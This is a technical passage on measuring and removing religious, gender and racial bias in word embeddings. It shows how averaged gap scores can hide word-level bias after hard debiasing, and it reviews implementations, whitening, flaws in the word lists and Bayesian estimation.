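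The consequence for the gaps follows from the same formula. Suppose that an equality set has one word from each group and that all the stereotype attributes are neutralised. Let m₁ be the mean distance from the set's words to the stereotype of group 1, and define m₂ and m₃ in the same way. These distances are the same for every word in the set. With two groups, the gaps against different attributes are

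gap of word 1 = m₂ − m₁

gap of word 2 = m₁ − m₂

and they add up to zero whatever the distances are. With three groups and attribute lists of equal length, the gaps are

gap of word 1 = (m₂ + m₃)/2 − m₁

gap of word 2 = (m₁ + m₃)/2 − m₂

gap of word 3 = (m₁ + m₂)/2 − m₃

Each distance is subtracted once and added twice at half weight, so the sum is again zero. If the lists differ in length, the weights are slightly uneven. Let N be the total number of attributes, n the number in the word's own stereotype, m the word's mean distance to that stereotype and m̄ its mean distance to all N attributes. Then

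gap = N / (N − n) × (m̄ − m)

and the average gap is close to zero as long as the lists have similar lengths.

The religion lists have four stereotype attributes for Jews, three for Christians and four for Muslims. Suppose that after hard debiasing, "jew", "christian" and "muslim" each have a mean distance of 0.95 from the Jewish attributes, 0.90 from the Christian ones and 0.80 from the Muslim ones.

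| Protected word | Distance to associated attributes | Distance to different attributes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| muslim | 0.80 | (4 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.90) / 7 = 0.929 | +0.129 |
| christian | 0.90 | (4 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.80) / 8 = 0.875 | −0.025 |
| jew | 0.95 | (3 × 0.90 + 4 × 0.80) / 7 = 0.843 | −0.107 |

The average gap is about −0.001, even though "muslim" is clearly closer to "violent" and "terrorist" than to the other groups' attributes. Someone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the words no longer leaned towards their own stereotypes. If the Muslim stereotype were at 0.60 instead of 0.80, the gap for "muslim" would rise to 0.329, but the average would still be only about −0.006.

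It's debatable whether the gap of 0.129 is still a bias against Muslims, since "christian" and "jew" are just as close to "terrorist" as "muslim" is. A program that ranks stereotype words by their similarity to "muslim" would put the Muslim stereotype first, but it would produce the same ranking for "christian". After successful hard debiasing, the gap reflects how close each list of attributes is to religious words in general, so interpreting it requires the distances of the other words in the set.

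The gaps against neutral and human words are not constrained this way. All three words may be closer to the stereotypes than to "tomato" and "clock", and then the average gap against neutral words stays positive.

### The cancellation in published tests

*Bias Mitigation (Debias)*, a guide to the debiasing methods in the WEFE software library, includes an example that shows how closely real embeddings follow this algebra. The guide applies hard debiasing for gender to a reduced word2vec embedding, then uses WEAT to compare how close eight male and eight female words are to career and family words. The WEAT score falls from 0.463 to 0.047, and it also falls to 0.047 in a second run that neutralises only the career and family words.

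Seven of the eight words on each side, such as "he" and "she" or "son" and "daughter", belong to equalised pairs, so their contributions cancel exactly. The remaining 0.047 in the second run must therefore come from the two unpaired words, "him" and "hers". The 90% drop is not the typical improvement for either group of words.

In *Thy Algorithm Shalt Not Bear False Witness*, Schlender and Spanakis (2021) applied hard debiasing for religion to three embeddings, using 11 equality sets. They reported WEAT and the difference between MAC and its ideal value of 1.

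| Embedding | WEAT before | WEAT after | Difference from ideal MAC before | Difference from ideal MAC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.395 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.110 |
| GloVe | 0.676 | 0.038 | 0.168 | 0.156 |
| ConceptNet | 0.767 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

The WEAT score almost disappears because the differences between equalised words lie in B, where neutralised attributes have no component. The MAC score barely changes because it depends on the mean of each set. In word2vec, the distances improved for words about Judaism but got slightly worse for words about Christianity and Islam. Schlender and Spanakis suggest that hard debiasing may have introduced new bias by removing the religion subspace too harshly. Averaging is a simpler explanation. If the words about Judaism began closest to the attributes, equalising would move them away and bring the others closer, as in the example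 with "he" and "nurse".

### When the equality breaks down

The result holds only for neutralised attributes. If the classifier mistakes a stereotype word for a gender-specific one, the word keeps its component in B, where equalising has put all the remaining differences between the protected words. In the earlier example, equalising "she" and "he" but leaving "nurse" in its original position gives distances of 0.11 and 1.05. The difference grows from 0.60 to 0.95, so debiasing strengthens this word's gender association. Such mistakes are likely in practice, because the classifier used by Bolukbasi and colleagues had an F-score of only 0.63, where 1 means finding every gender-specific word with no false positives.

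A protected word may also belong to several equality sets. The race lists, as WEFE reproduces them, have six defining sets. Three describe people, and "asian" is in all three: with "black" and "caucasian", with "african" and "caucasian", and with "black" and "white". The other three combine five place names, such as "africa", "europe" and "china".

If a program equalises these sets in order, each new vector for "asian" overwrites the previous one. At the end, "black", "white" and "asian" are equally close to every neutralised word, and so are "african" and "caucasian". But "caucasian" no longer matches "asian", although two of the sets contain both. The pair "african" and "caucasian" also no longer has an Asian counterpart, so its gaps need not cancel.

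A one-dimensional subspace causes a different problem, because equalising moves each word to one of two fixed points, depending on whether it is above or below the mean of its set. With three words, at least two must end up at the same point. Suppose "christian" is at 0.30 along the line, "jew" at −0.05 and "muslim" at −0.25, so that their mean is zero. Equalising then gives "jew" and "muslim" identical vectors. If "jew" had started at 0.10, the mean would be 0.05 and "jew" would end up with the same vector as "christian" instead. Running Manzini's code on the religion lists with the default k = 1 will give two of the three words identical vectors, whereas k = 2 allows three different vectors.

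### Soft debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed soft debiasing for users who want to keep distinctions such as the legal sense of "grandfather". It multiplies every word vector by one matrix A, chosen to minimise

‖(AW)ᵀ(AW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(AN)ᵀ(AB)‖²

Here W contains the vectors of the whole vocabulary, N those of the neutral words and B the directions of the bias subspace. The squared double bars stand for the sum of the squared entries. WᵀW is a table of the dot products between all pairs of words, so the first term penalises any change in those dot products. The second term penalises any remaining similarity between neutral words and the bias directions. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and both research groups used 0.2.

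Soft debiasing has no equalising step, so "muslim" and "christian" can keep different distances to "terrorist" even if λ is large enough to neutralise "terrorist" completely. The gaps therefore need not cancel, so an average near zero would be a real finding about the embedding, though not about any particular word.

The effect of λ also depends on the size of the vocabulary. In the simplest case, the bias subspace is a single direction that is also a principal direction of the vocabulary, and nearly all words are neutral. Minimising the formula then leaves each neutral word with the fraction

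S / (S + λ)

of its original similarity to the bias direction, where S is the sum of the squared components of all the words along that direction. With 10,000 words and an average squared component of 0.01, S is 100. A λ of 0.2 would then leave 99.8% of the bias component in place.

This is consistent with Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that soft debiasing was less effective than hard debiasing at removing gender stereotypes from analogies. It's harder to reconcile with Manzini and colleagues' results, where the soft method increased the average distance more than the hard method did for both gender and race. At λ = 0.2, the exact minimum of the formula would hardly change the vectors of a large vocabulary, so the matrix they computed may have been some way from that minimum.

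### How implementations differ

The published formulas leave the choice of word lists to the user, and WEFE's example for race appears to use the wrong ones. It uses the six sets above as defining sets but equalises three lists of stereotype words instead. One list contains "manager", "redneck" and four other words, another has four occupations, such as "engineer", and the third includes "criminal" and "musician". According to a comment in WEFE's source code, the equality sets are the same as the defining sets, which agrees with the paper, so the example is probably a mistake. WEFE's page on the word lists may explain it, since that page presents the "definitional sets" and "analogies templates" together as the format for debiasing.

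The mistake would largely undo the debiasing. The program first neutralises every word outside the defining sets, including "criminal" and "manager". It then equalises the stereotype lists using vectors stored before neutralising, which gives the words in those lists a new component in the bias subspace. This component can be very large. If the six words in the list with "manager" have an average similarity of 0.2 to each other, each new vector has length 1 and its component in the bias subspace has length at least 0.82. The words "black", "white" and "asian" also keep their own components in that subspace, so "criminal" need not be equally close to all three. "Manager" and "redneck" become identical outside the subspace.

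The guide does not measure whether this happened. Its final comparison for race prints "0.08 < 0.074", which is false and uses variables left over from an earlier gender test. WEFE also uses ten components by default. The sets link the ten race words into two clusters of five, so the words differ along at most eight independent directions, and the last two components are unrelated to race.

Responsibly, another software library, handles only pairs of words and a single bias direction. It accepts "soft" as a debiasing method but has no code for it, so a user who selects it gets the original vectors back without an error message. Its source code also notes a discrepancy in the original work on gender. The article by Bolukbasi and colleagues describes a principal component analysis of ten differences such as "she" minus "he", but their code analyses each word's difference from the mean of its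 pair. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average of its inputs. The ten differences all point roughly from male to female, so subtracting their average would remove much of the gender direction that the analysis is meant to find. The two differences from a pair's mean are opposites and already average zero, so subtracting the average leaves the gender direction intact.

### Removing more of the subspace

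A small subspace misses some of the differences between groups, so one possible fix is to remove more directions. Kresin and colleagues tested this for gender in GloVe, word2vec and FastText in a June 2026 study. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation, below the 50% that Responsibly requires to continue. The first five together accounted for nearly 80%, and the first ten for over 93%.

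While direct bias collapsed with the first component, WEAT moved irregularly. It also barely responded when they removed any single component on its own. The formula for WEAT suggests why. Ignoring the rescaling of the vectors, a direction u contributes

((x̄ − ȳ) · u) × ((ā − b̄) · u)

to the difference between two groups of words with means x̄ and ȳ in their association with two attribute sets with means ā and b̄. This product can be negative, and removing such a direction raises the score. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the gendered pairs vary along them, which need not match how much they contribute to a stereotype.

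Kresin and colleagues also measured the damage to the embeddings. The average distance between a word's old and new vectors increased with every component they removed. This was inevitable, because the components are at right angles to each other and each removal can only add to the displacement. A more informative measure is the share of a word's original nearest neighbours that it keeps, which declined overall as they removed more components. They found no number of components that was best for all three embeddings and all the measures.

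Their experiment removed components without equalising any words. Equalising complete pairs such as "she" and "he" would have brought the difference in WEAT to zero with only one component removed, provided the attributes were neutralised. But equalising helps only the words on the list. A second test in WEFE's gender example compares how close male names such as "Paul" and female names such as "Amy" are to pleasant and unpleasant words. None of these names belongs to an equalised pair, and the score fell only from 0.074 to 0.055. The religion lists include "muslim" and "mosque" but not "muslims" or "mosques", so equalising doesn't guarantee that the plurals will be as close to "terrorist" as "christians" or "churches" are.

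## How to measure the gaps for each protected word

An average gap near zero can hide large gaps for individual words, so each protected word needs its own measurement before and after debiasing. The gaps are easy to calculate, but it is harder to choose the comparison words and judge how much the result depends on them. The procedure below extends one that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak used.

1. Match each protected word with its own group's stereotype.
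2. Add control words that belong to no stereotype.
3. Calculate the distance from each protected word to every attribute and control word, in both the original and the debiased embedding, and keep every single distance.
4. Estimate the gaps of each protected word in both embeddings, with intervals that show the uncertainty.
5. For each word, subtract the gap before debiasing from the gap afterwards.

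For "muslim", the third step gives roughly 300 distances in each embedding. A reader who doubts that "liberal" belongs in a stereotype can delete it from the full table and recalculate the gaps, which isn't possible if only an average is published.

The full table also shows whether debiasing affects some kinds of words more than others. In *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, Sugino and Itoh (2025) removed gender bias from an embedding of Japanese Wikipedia and checked whether a classifier still put words in the same news category. The effect differed greatly between the five categories.

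### Unrelated words are not at a distance of 1

In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) drew 100,000 random pairs of words from the Google News embedding. The average similarity was 0.13, so the average distance was 0.87 instead of the theoretical 1. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) found an average similarity of 0.059 among 2,000 words in the same embedding, presumably because they sampled from a different vocabulary. In the GloVe embedding, they found that the average similarity was 0.192, with a standard deviation of 0.211, so many random pairs are less than 0.6 apart.

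A distance of 0.87 between "muslim" and "terrorist" would be ordinary against the baseline of Zhang and colleagues. The right baseline depends on the embedding and on the kind of words being compared, so it has to come from control words.

Random words have positive similarity because their vectors share a common part. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) differ only in the second coordinate and have a similarity of 0.8. Subtracting their mean, (3, 0), leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. The gap is a difference between two mean distances, so the common part would cancel if it brought every word closer to "muslim" by the same amount.

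The amount varies from word to word, and one reason is frequency. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, point out that the squared length of a word's vector depends on the logarithm of the word's frequency. Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths. Suppose a protected word with a vector of length 2 has a dot product of 2 with each of two attributes, whose vectors have lengths 4 and 5. The similarities are then 0.25 and 0.20, although the dot products are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that cosine similarity is misleading in this way for an embedding that perfectly reproduces the statistics of its text. Real embeddings only approximate those statistics, but the problem is still a good reason to choose control words about as frequent as the attributes.

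Control words should also resemble the attributes in other ways. Most of the religion attributes are unflattering adjectives, while most of the control words are nouns and verbs with little emotional tone. If "muslim" is closer to "violent" than to "tomato", that might be because people discuss religion and violence in the same kind of text. Unflattering adjectives that belong to no religious stereotype, such as "clumsy" or "boring", would be fairer controls. The gender attributes are all jobs, so the best controls for them would be jobs that belong to neither gender stereotype.

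### Whitening the embedding

Ono and colleagues try to correct the uneven geometry itself. Their method, ZCA whitening, replaces each vector x with

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where μ is the mean vector of a large sample of words. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. Subtracting μ removes the common part. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) compresses the directions in which the vectors vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little, until the variation is the same in every direction. This reduced the average similarity of random words to 0.040 in GloVe and 0.013 in word2vec.

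In August 2026 Ono and colleagues reported the effect of whitening on ten standard WEAT tests in seven embeddings. Of the 70 results, 12 were significant only before whitening and 10 only afterwards. A tiny change can move a result across the significance threshold, so these counts exaggerate the effect somewhat, but some changes were large. In GloVe, the effect size for associating European-American names with pleasant words and African-American names with unpleasant ones fell from 0.95 to 0.24.

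It is less clear that whitened distances are more accurate. Ono and colleagues compared cosine similarities with human ratings of how similar words or sentences are. Whitening improved the agreement for GloVe on all three sets of ratings. For word2vec, the type of embedding that Manzini and colleagues trained on Reddit, agreement improved slightly on one set and declined slightly on two. Whitening is therefore a useful check on gaps in a word2vec embedding, but there is no strong reason to prefer the whitened figures. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting both.

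Whitening an embedding after hard debiasing can shrink the gaps, which would look like successful debiasing. Neutralising leaves almost no words with a component in the bias subspace, so there is little variation there and whitening stretches those directions. The protected words still have components there, so they would end up pointing mostly into the bias subspace. The gaps would shrink because the protected words' distances to all the stereotype words would move towards 1. Reusing the original embedding's whitening matrix avoids this but generally destroys the exact equalities that hard debiasing creates. It is safer to whiten the original embedding first, debias the whitened vectors and compare gaps within the whitened space.

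### Faults in the existing word lists

The lists that Manzini and colleagues compiled have only three or four attributes for each religion and four to six for each racial group. This matters because distances vary so much. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak print 15 of the religion distances as a sample, and these have a standard deviation of 0.23. If the distances from "muslim" have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of its four associated distances has a standard error of 0.2/√4 = 0.1, and the mean of its seven different ones has a standard error of about 0.076. The standard error of the gap is then

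√(0.1² + 0.076²) ≈ 0.125

The gap of 0.145 in the earlier example would be barely larger than its standard error, so another researcher who picked different words for the same stereotypes could easily find no gap.

Another problem with the race lists is that "black" and "white" are also colours. The single vector for "black" mixes its use for people with its use for coats, coffee and paint, so its distance to "criminal" partly reflects the colour. "Caucasian" avoids this ambiguity but is rarer and more formal. The lists also use "america" and "europe" as words for white people, so matching them with their group's stereotype makes "redneck" and "hillbilly" associated attributes of "europe". "Asian" belongs to several sets but should count only once.

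The control lists have faults too. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's neutral words include "eid", a Muslim festival, and "epistles" and "parable", which are mainly familiar from the New Testament. For gender, the problem words are first names such as "billy" and "allie", and occupations such as "marshals" and "examiner". The neutral list also includes "forceful", which is one of the masculine traits that Zhang and colleagues took from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a psychological questionnaire.

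These mistakes do little harm because the neutral list is long. If "eid" had a distance of 0.3 from "muslim" and a typical neutral word had a distance of 0.9, including "eid" would lower the mean of 200 distances by 0.003. One equally unsuitable word among four associated attributes would shift their mean by 0.15. The human list has a more general weakness because it includes words such as "storage", "window" and "policies", which have no special connection with people. The human gap is therefore a less strict test than its name suggests.

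It is also not entirely clear which attributes Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak used. Their appendix lists the Christian stereotype as "judgemental", "conservative" and "familial", but their sample of distances and their plots have "critical" instead of "judgemental". Because there are only three attributes, replacing one could change the gap for "christian" considerably.

### How much results depend on the words

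Researchers often reuse one another's word lists. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists from 18 influential papers on measuring bias, and 7 of the papers had reused earlier lists. Some lists were unsuitable. For example, a list of Black names and a list of white names both contained "harris" and "robinson".

To see whether the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno took six lists of female words from earlier papers and measured, in embeddings trained on book reviews, how close each list was to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely for reviews of history and biography. Some disagreement was to be expected, because one list contained words like "nanny" and "socialite". Still, a list that works well in one embedding may not work in another.

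Zhang and colleagues varied the protected words instead. For 320 occupations in the Google News embedding, they subtracted the similarity to "he" from the similarity to "she", then repeated this with nine other pairs, such as "woman" and "man". Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned towards the same gender for all ten pairs. On average, 69% of switches between pairs changed an occupation's score by more than 0.053, the standard deviation of such scores among common words. Plurals also caused reversals. With "she" and "he", "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female.

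Geometry explains many of the reversals. Zhang and colleagues found that differences such as "she" minus "he" and "woman" minus "man" have an average cosine of 0.5 with each other, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two differences at this angle give a randomly directed vector opposite signs one third of the time (60/180). Some reversals probably concern occupations with almost no lean, for which the sign means little, but the changes in size are harder to dismiss.

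These scores compare one occupation with two protected words, whereas a gap compares one protected word with many attributes. The same caution applies to gaps, since one found for "muslim" may not hold for "muslims" or "islamic". Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak suggest including several forms of each word. Each gap can also easily be recalculated with one attribute left out at a time. If the gap for "muslim" disappears without "terrorist", it depends on that one word and isn't evidence of a stereotype.

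Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) found more reassuring results in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*. They trained embeddings on three collections of text with two algorithms, repeating each combination 32 times and changing only the random starting values. Most words had similar gender scores in all 32 copies. Related words, such as a list of eight words about science, also tended to give consistent scores. Scores for rare words were less reliable, but even in the full vocabulary of a word2vec embedding, only 0.1% of words fell below 0.5 on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency.

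Du and colleagues also conclude that three common scoring rules "fail to agree with one another", although the rules' scores for different words were strongly correlated (0.84 to 0.92). The paper's consistency measure tests only whether the rules agree, for a single word, about which pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", make that word look more male or more female.

A comparison before and after debiasing measures the same copy of an embedding twice, so the copy's random starting values affect both measurements. To show that a debiasing method generally helps "muslim", researchers would have to debias several copies trained from different random starting values and measure the gap in each.

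### A model for short lists

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak estimate the mean distances with a hierarchical Bayesian model. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to give a posterior distribution. In a hierarchical model, the estimate for each word depends partly on the data for the other words.

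In the formulas below, "~" means "is drawn from". The model treats each distance i between a protected word p and another word as a draw from a normal distribution:

distanceᵢ ~ Normal(μᵢ, σᵢ)

The mean μᵢ is one of four numbers belonging to p: a[p] if the other word is an associated attribute, d[p] if it is a different attribute, h[p] if it is a human word and n[p] if it is a neutral word. The 15 religion words therefore have 60 means. Each type of mean has its own distribution across the protected words:

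a[p] ~ Normal(ā, σₐ)

d[p] ~ Normal(d̄, σ_d)

h[p] ~ Normal(h̄, σ_h)

n[p] ~ Normal(n̄, σₙ)

Here ā is the overall mean distance between protected words and their associated attributes, and σₐ is the amount by which individual protected words differ from it. The priors for these quantities are

ā, d̄, h̄, n̄ ~ Normal(1, 0.3)

σₐ, σ_d, σ_h, σₙ ~ Exponential(2)

The first line puts 99.7% of the probability for each overall mean between 0.1 and 1.9. (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak mistakenly give this range as −0.2 to 2.2.) The priors are the same for all four types of words, so the model assumes no bias in advance. The exponential distribution has a mean of 0.5, which allows protected words to differ from each other far more than they probably do. The article does not state a prior for σᵢ, the variation of individual distances around their mean, so anyone repeating the analysis has to look for it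 in the published code.

The hierarchy steadies the estimates from short lists by pulling each word's mean towards the overall mean, which statisticians call partial pooling. If the standard deviations are known, and σ is the variation of single distances, the estimate is approximately

estimate of a[p] = k × (observed mean for p) + (1 − k) × ā

k = σₐ² / (σₐ² + σ²/m)

where m is the number of associated attributes. Suppose that σₐ is 0.1 and σ is 0.2. With four attributes, k is 0.5. If "muslim" has an observed mean of 0.60 and the overall mean is 0.90, the estimate is 0.75. Its uncertainty falls too, from a standard error of 0.1 to a posterior standard deviation of 0.07. With 200 neutral words, k is 0.98, so pooling barely changes that mean.

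Pooling makes errors smaller on average, but it can make the estimate for a particular word worse. If the neutral words are at 0.95, the observed gap for "muslim" is 0.35 and the pooled gap is only about 0.20. Some of the difference corrects for chance, but if "muslim" really is the most stereotyped word in the list, the model will understate how stereotyped it is. The simplest safeguard is to report the observed gap next to the pooled one. It would also make sense to pool "muslim" first with "islam", "imam" and the other words about Islam, since these share the same stereotype, and only then with words about other religions.

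Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak assessed the model with a posterior predictive check, simulating distances from the fitted model and comparing them with the real ones. In the example they describe, 90% of the real distances fell inside the model's 89% intervals and 55% inside its 50% intervals, so the model gets the overall spread right. But a single normal distribution fitted to all the distances might also pass this test, so it isn't much evidence that the estimates for individual words are correct.

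### Attributes that recur

The model has no term for individual attributes, although each attribute appears in the distances of all 15 religion words. If "dirty" is far from religious words in general, this affects 15 distances at once, but the model treats them as independent. One could fix this by adding a term for each attribute or control word w:

distance(p, w) = (mean for p and the set containing w) + u[w] + error

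u[w] ~ Normal(0, σᵤ)

Leaving out u[w] makes the overall means look too certain. With 55 associated distances and a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of ā would be 0.2/√55 = 0.027 if the distances were independent. If half of the variance comes from the 11 attributes, it is really about

√(0.02/11 + 0.02/55) = 0.047

The omission matters less for a single protected word, because each attribute appears only once among that word's distances. But when "muslim", "islam" and "imam" all have positive gaps, the three results are not independent evidence, because they rely on the same four attributes.

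The problem gets worse after hard debiasing, which is meant to make all the words in an equality set equally far from each attribute. The 165 religion distances then contain only 55 distinct values, each appearing three times, and a model without attribute terms treats the repeats as independent observations.

The attribute terms, u[w], also let us measure two kinds of bias separately. The ordinary gap, which includes u[w], measures whether "muslim" is closer to its own stereotype than to the others. Without u[w], the estimate measures whether "muslim" is closer to "terrorist" than we would expect from the distances between "terrorist" and the other religious words. Hard debiasing removes this second bias within an equality set but can leave the ordinary gap as large as before.

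### From mean distances to a change in the gap

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak look for differences between types of words by checking whether the 89% intervals of the mean distances overlap. They call this a crude approximation, and it can be misleading. Suppose a word's mean distance is 0.80 to its associated attributes and 0.95 to the different ones, with independent normal posteriors that each have a standard deviation of 0.05. The 89% intervals are 0.72 to 0.88 and 0.87 to 1.03, so they overlap. But the gap is 0.15 with a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071, so its 89% interval is 0.04 to 0.26, and the probability that it is positive is about 98%.

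Calculating the posterior distribution of the gap itself is better. Software for Bayesian analysis produces thousands of draws from the posterior distribution, each containing a value for every mean. Subtracting a[p] from d[p] in each draw gives the gap against different attributes. The narrowest range containing 89% of these differences is the posterior interval, and the share above zero is the probability that the gap is positive.

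Measuring the effect of debiasing requires one more subtraction, which should make use of both embeddings containing the same words. The following distances are invented.

| Associated attribute | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| terrorist | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| violent | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| uneducated | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| dirty | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.745 | 0.065 |

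If one estimates the two means separately and then subtracts them, the change of 0.065 has a standard error of 0.106 and could easily be due to chance. But every distance rose by a similar amount, and the standard error of the four changes is only 0.006. Separate models for the two embeddings ignore this pairing and make the effect of debiasing look much more uncertain than it is. The remedy is to model the changes in distance directly. The change in the gap is then

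mean change over the comparison set − mean change over the associated attributes

If the different attributes also moved away by 0.065 on average, the gap has not changed. This is arithmetic, so it has no uncertainty for the listed words. The intervals matter only for conclusions about other words that could have been in the lists.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak would rather not use a single score for the whole embedding. If someone insists on one, they suggest the mean difference between human and associated distances, with its uncertainty. This is the average human gap, so it's better than MAC, but gaps of opposite sign can still cancel each other out.

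### Other scores for single words

WEAT's association score is already a word-level measure, equivalent to the gap against different attributes when there are two groups. Standardising it can hide how small a difference is. Ethayarajh and colleagues applied WEAT to two words, "door" and "curtain". "Door" was more male than "curtain" by 0.021 when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female by 0.071 when they were "woman" and "man". Both effect sizes were 2, the maximum. For two words, the standard deviation is always half the difference between their scores, so the effect size is 2 or −2 however small that difference is. A gap for a single word should therefore stay in units of distance.

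Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a different score, the relational inner product association (RIPA):

RIPA(w) = w · b

Here b is a direction vector of length 1 derived from pairs such as "man" and "woman", and the word vector w keeps its original length. The sign of the score shows which gender the word is associated with. They compared RIPA scores with the values expected from the training text and found that word2vec does not make most words more gendered on average, but does amplify the association for stereotyped words like "nurse". An average over the whole vocabulary would hide this.

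Ethayarajh and colleagues also expected RIPA to be robust to the choice of pair, as long as the pairs differ in roughly the same direction. Their example was replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen". When Zhang and colleagues made this change, 91 of the 320 occupations switched from one gender association to the other.

RIPA is not well suited to measuring the gaps for protected words. It scores "nurse" on a line from "she" to "he". Scoring "muslim" in the same way would require a line between two stereotypes, such as "terrorist" and "greedy", which are not natural opposites. RIPA could also compare only two of the three religions at a time. Like direct bias, it is always zero for neutralised words if b is the direction that hard debiasing removed.

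*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) nevertheless reports RIPA in a way worth copying. For every training method, it gives each word's lowest, median and highest score across ten embeddings, which shows both which words the method helped and how consistently. The study did not use RIPA for indirect stereotypes, partly because the choice of pairs affects the scores and partly because it treats such associations as undesirable only in aggregate. The second reason hardly applies to a direct association between "muslim" and "terrorist", which could by itself affect a search for "muslim".

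A more recent option is ML-EAT, which Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe introduced in 2024. According to Ono and colleagues, it evaluates associations at several levels to make them easier to interpret, and it flags embeddings whose cosine similarities are unreliable because the vectors all point in similar directions. It does not correct this problem, so they suggest combining it with whitening.

### How many words are enough

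In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020), Kawin Ethayarajh used Bernstein's inequality to calculate confidence intervals for classifier bias. He concluded that data sets such as WinoBias, which contains sentences for testing gender bias, need to be much larger. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak report that this method would require more than 11,903 data points for a 95% confidence interval, far more than any existing word list contains.

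This figure should not discourage anyone from measuring gaps. Any sample gives some 95% interval, so a minimum number makes sense only for an interval of a certain width, which Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak don't mention. The figure also comes from the decisions of classifiers and not from cosine distances. For the mean of m independent distances, Bernstein's inequality says that

probability of an error above t ≤ 2 × exp( −m t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3) )

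where σ is the standard deviation of the distances and M is the most that a single distance can differ from the true mean. With σ = 0.2, M = 2 and a permitted error of t = 0.05, the right-hand side falls to 5% at about 217 attributes. The usual normal approximation gives 62. Either number is achievable for a determined researcher, but both are far above the four attributes in the Muslim stereotype.

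Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak reply that Bayesian intervals are informative for lists of any length and get narrower as researchers extend the lists. They are right, and this makes their method more practical. But Bernstein's inequality also gives an interval for any sample. The Bayesian interval is narrower because it relies on the additional assumptions that distances follow a normal distribution and that protected words resemble each other. If these assumptions are wrong, the extra precision is unjustified.

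Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak recommend longer lists. Synonyms are the easiest words to add, but adding many of them helps less than a researcher might expect. If "filthy" is about as far from "muslim" as "dirty" is, adding "filthy" to a list that already contains "dirty" provides hardly any new information. A better list would cover more aspects of the stereotype, preferably with words the researcher chose before looking at any distances.

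## What happened to individual words in the debiased Reddit embeddings

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak checked what happened to individual words in the hard-debiased Reddit embeddings that Manzini and colleagues published for gender, religion and race. They used their hierarchical model to estimate how far each protected word was from the associated, different, neutral and human words before and after debiasing. On average, the associated and different words ended up about equally far from the protected words, but for most individual protected words the pattern of distances hardly changed.

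### Little clear bias to begin with

Even before debiasing, the stereotypes were hard to find. In the Reddit, Google News and GloVe embeddings, the religion words were not systematically closer to their associated attributes than to the different ones. The same was true of the race words in Google News and GloVe. In the Reddit embedding, the race words were closer to both kinds of attributes than to the control words, but not clearly closer to one kind than the other. The gender words were much closer to both kinds than to the control words.

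The results for single words were more mixed. Some protected words were closer to other groups' stereotypes than to their own, while others were close to their own stereotype but also to the control words. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak saw noticeable differences for single words only among the gender words, and in the Reddit embedding some of those leaned slightly towards the opposite gender's stereotype. They concluded that lists this short usually give no strong reason to claim systematic bias.

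Manzini and colleagues concluded from analogies that the embedding was biased. They trained five embeddings on the same text and kept only the analogies that appeared in all five, including "jew is to greedy as muslim is to powerless" and "black is to homeless as caucasian is to servicemen". These analogies are therefore unlikely to be accidents of training. But Manzini and colleagues printed only a small selection, and a few striking analogies don't show that all the words in a stereotype are close to the group's word, since "greedy" can be close to "jew" even if "cheap", "hairy" and "liberal" are not.

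The Bayesian analysis could also have missed real gaps. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak tried it on the first of the standard WEAT tests, which compares flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words. Few would dispute that people write about flowers more pleasantly than about insects, yet the associated words were only slightly closer than neutral ones. For "muslim", a standard error of 0.125, as in the earlier estimate, would give an 89% interval extending 0.20 on either side of the estimated gap. Pooling narrows the interval somewhat, but the analysis could still easily miss a real gap of 0.15.

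### How many distances look unrelated

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also counted how many distances fell within a band around 1, the theoretical distance between unrelated words. They based the band's width on the original MAC, which was 0.859 for religion, so the religion band runs from 0.859 to 1.141. Word pairs inside it are less similar than the average that supposedly needed correcting.

| Word list | Band of distances | Neutral words | Human words | Different attributes | Associated attributes |
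|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.859 to 1.141 | 56% → 59% | 55% → 59% | 43% → 63% | 36% → 63% |
| Gender | 0.623 to 1.377 | 96% → 96% | 87% → 92% | 53% → 51% | 47% → 51% |
| Race | 0.892 to 1.108 | 46% → 48% | 67% → 55% | 39% → 36% | 33% → 38% |

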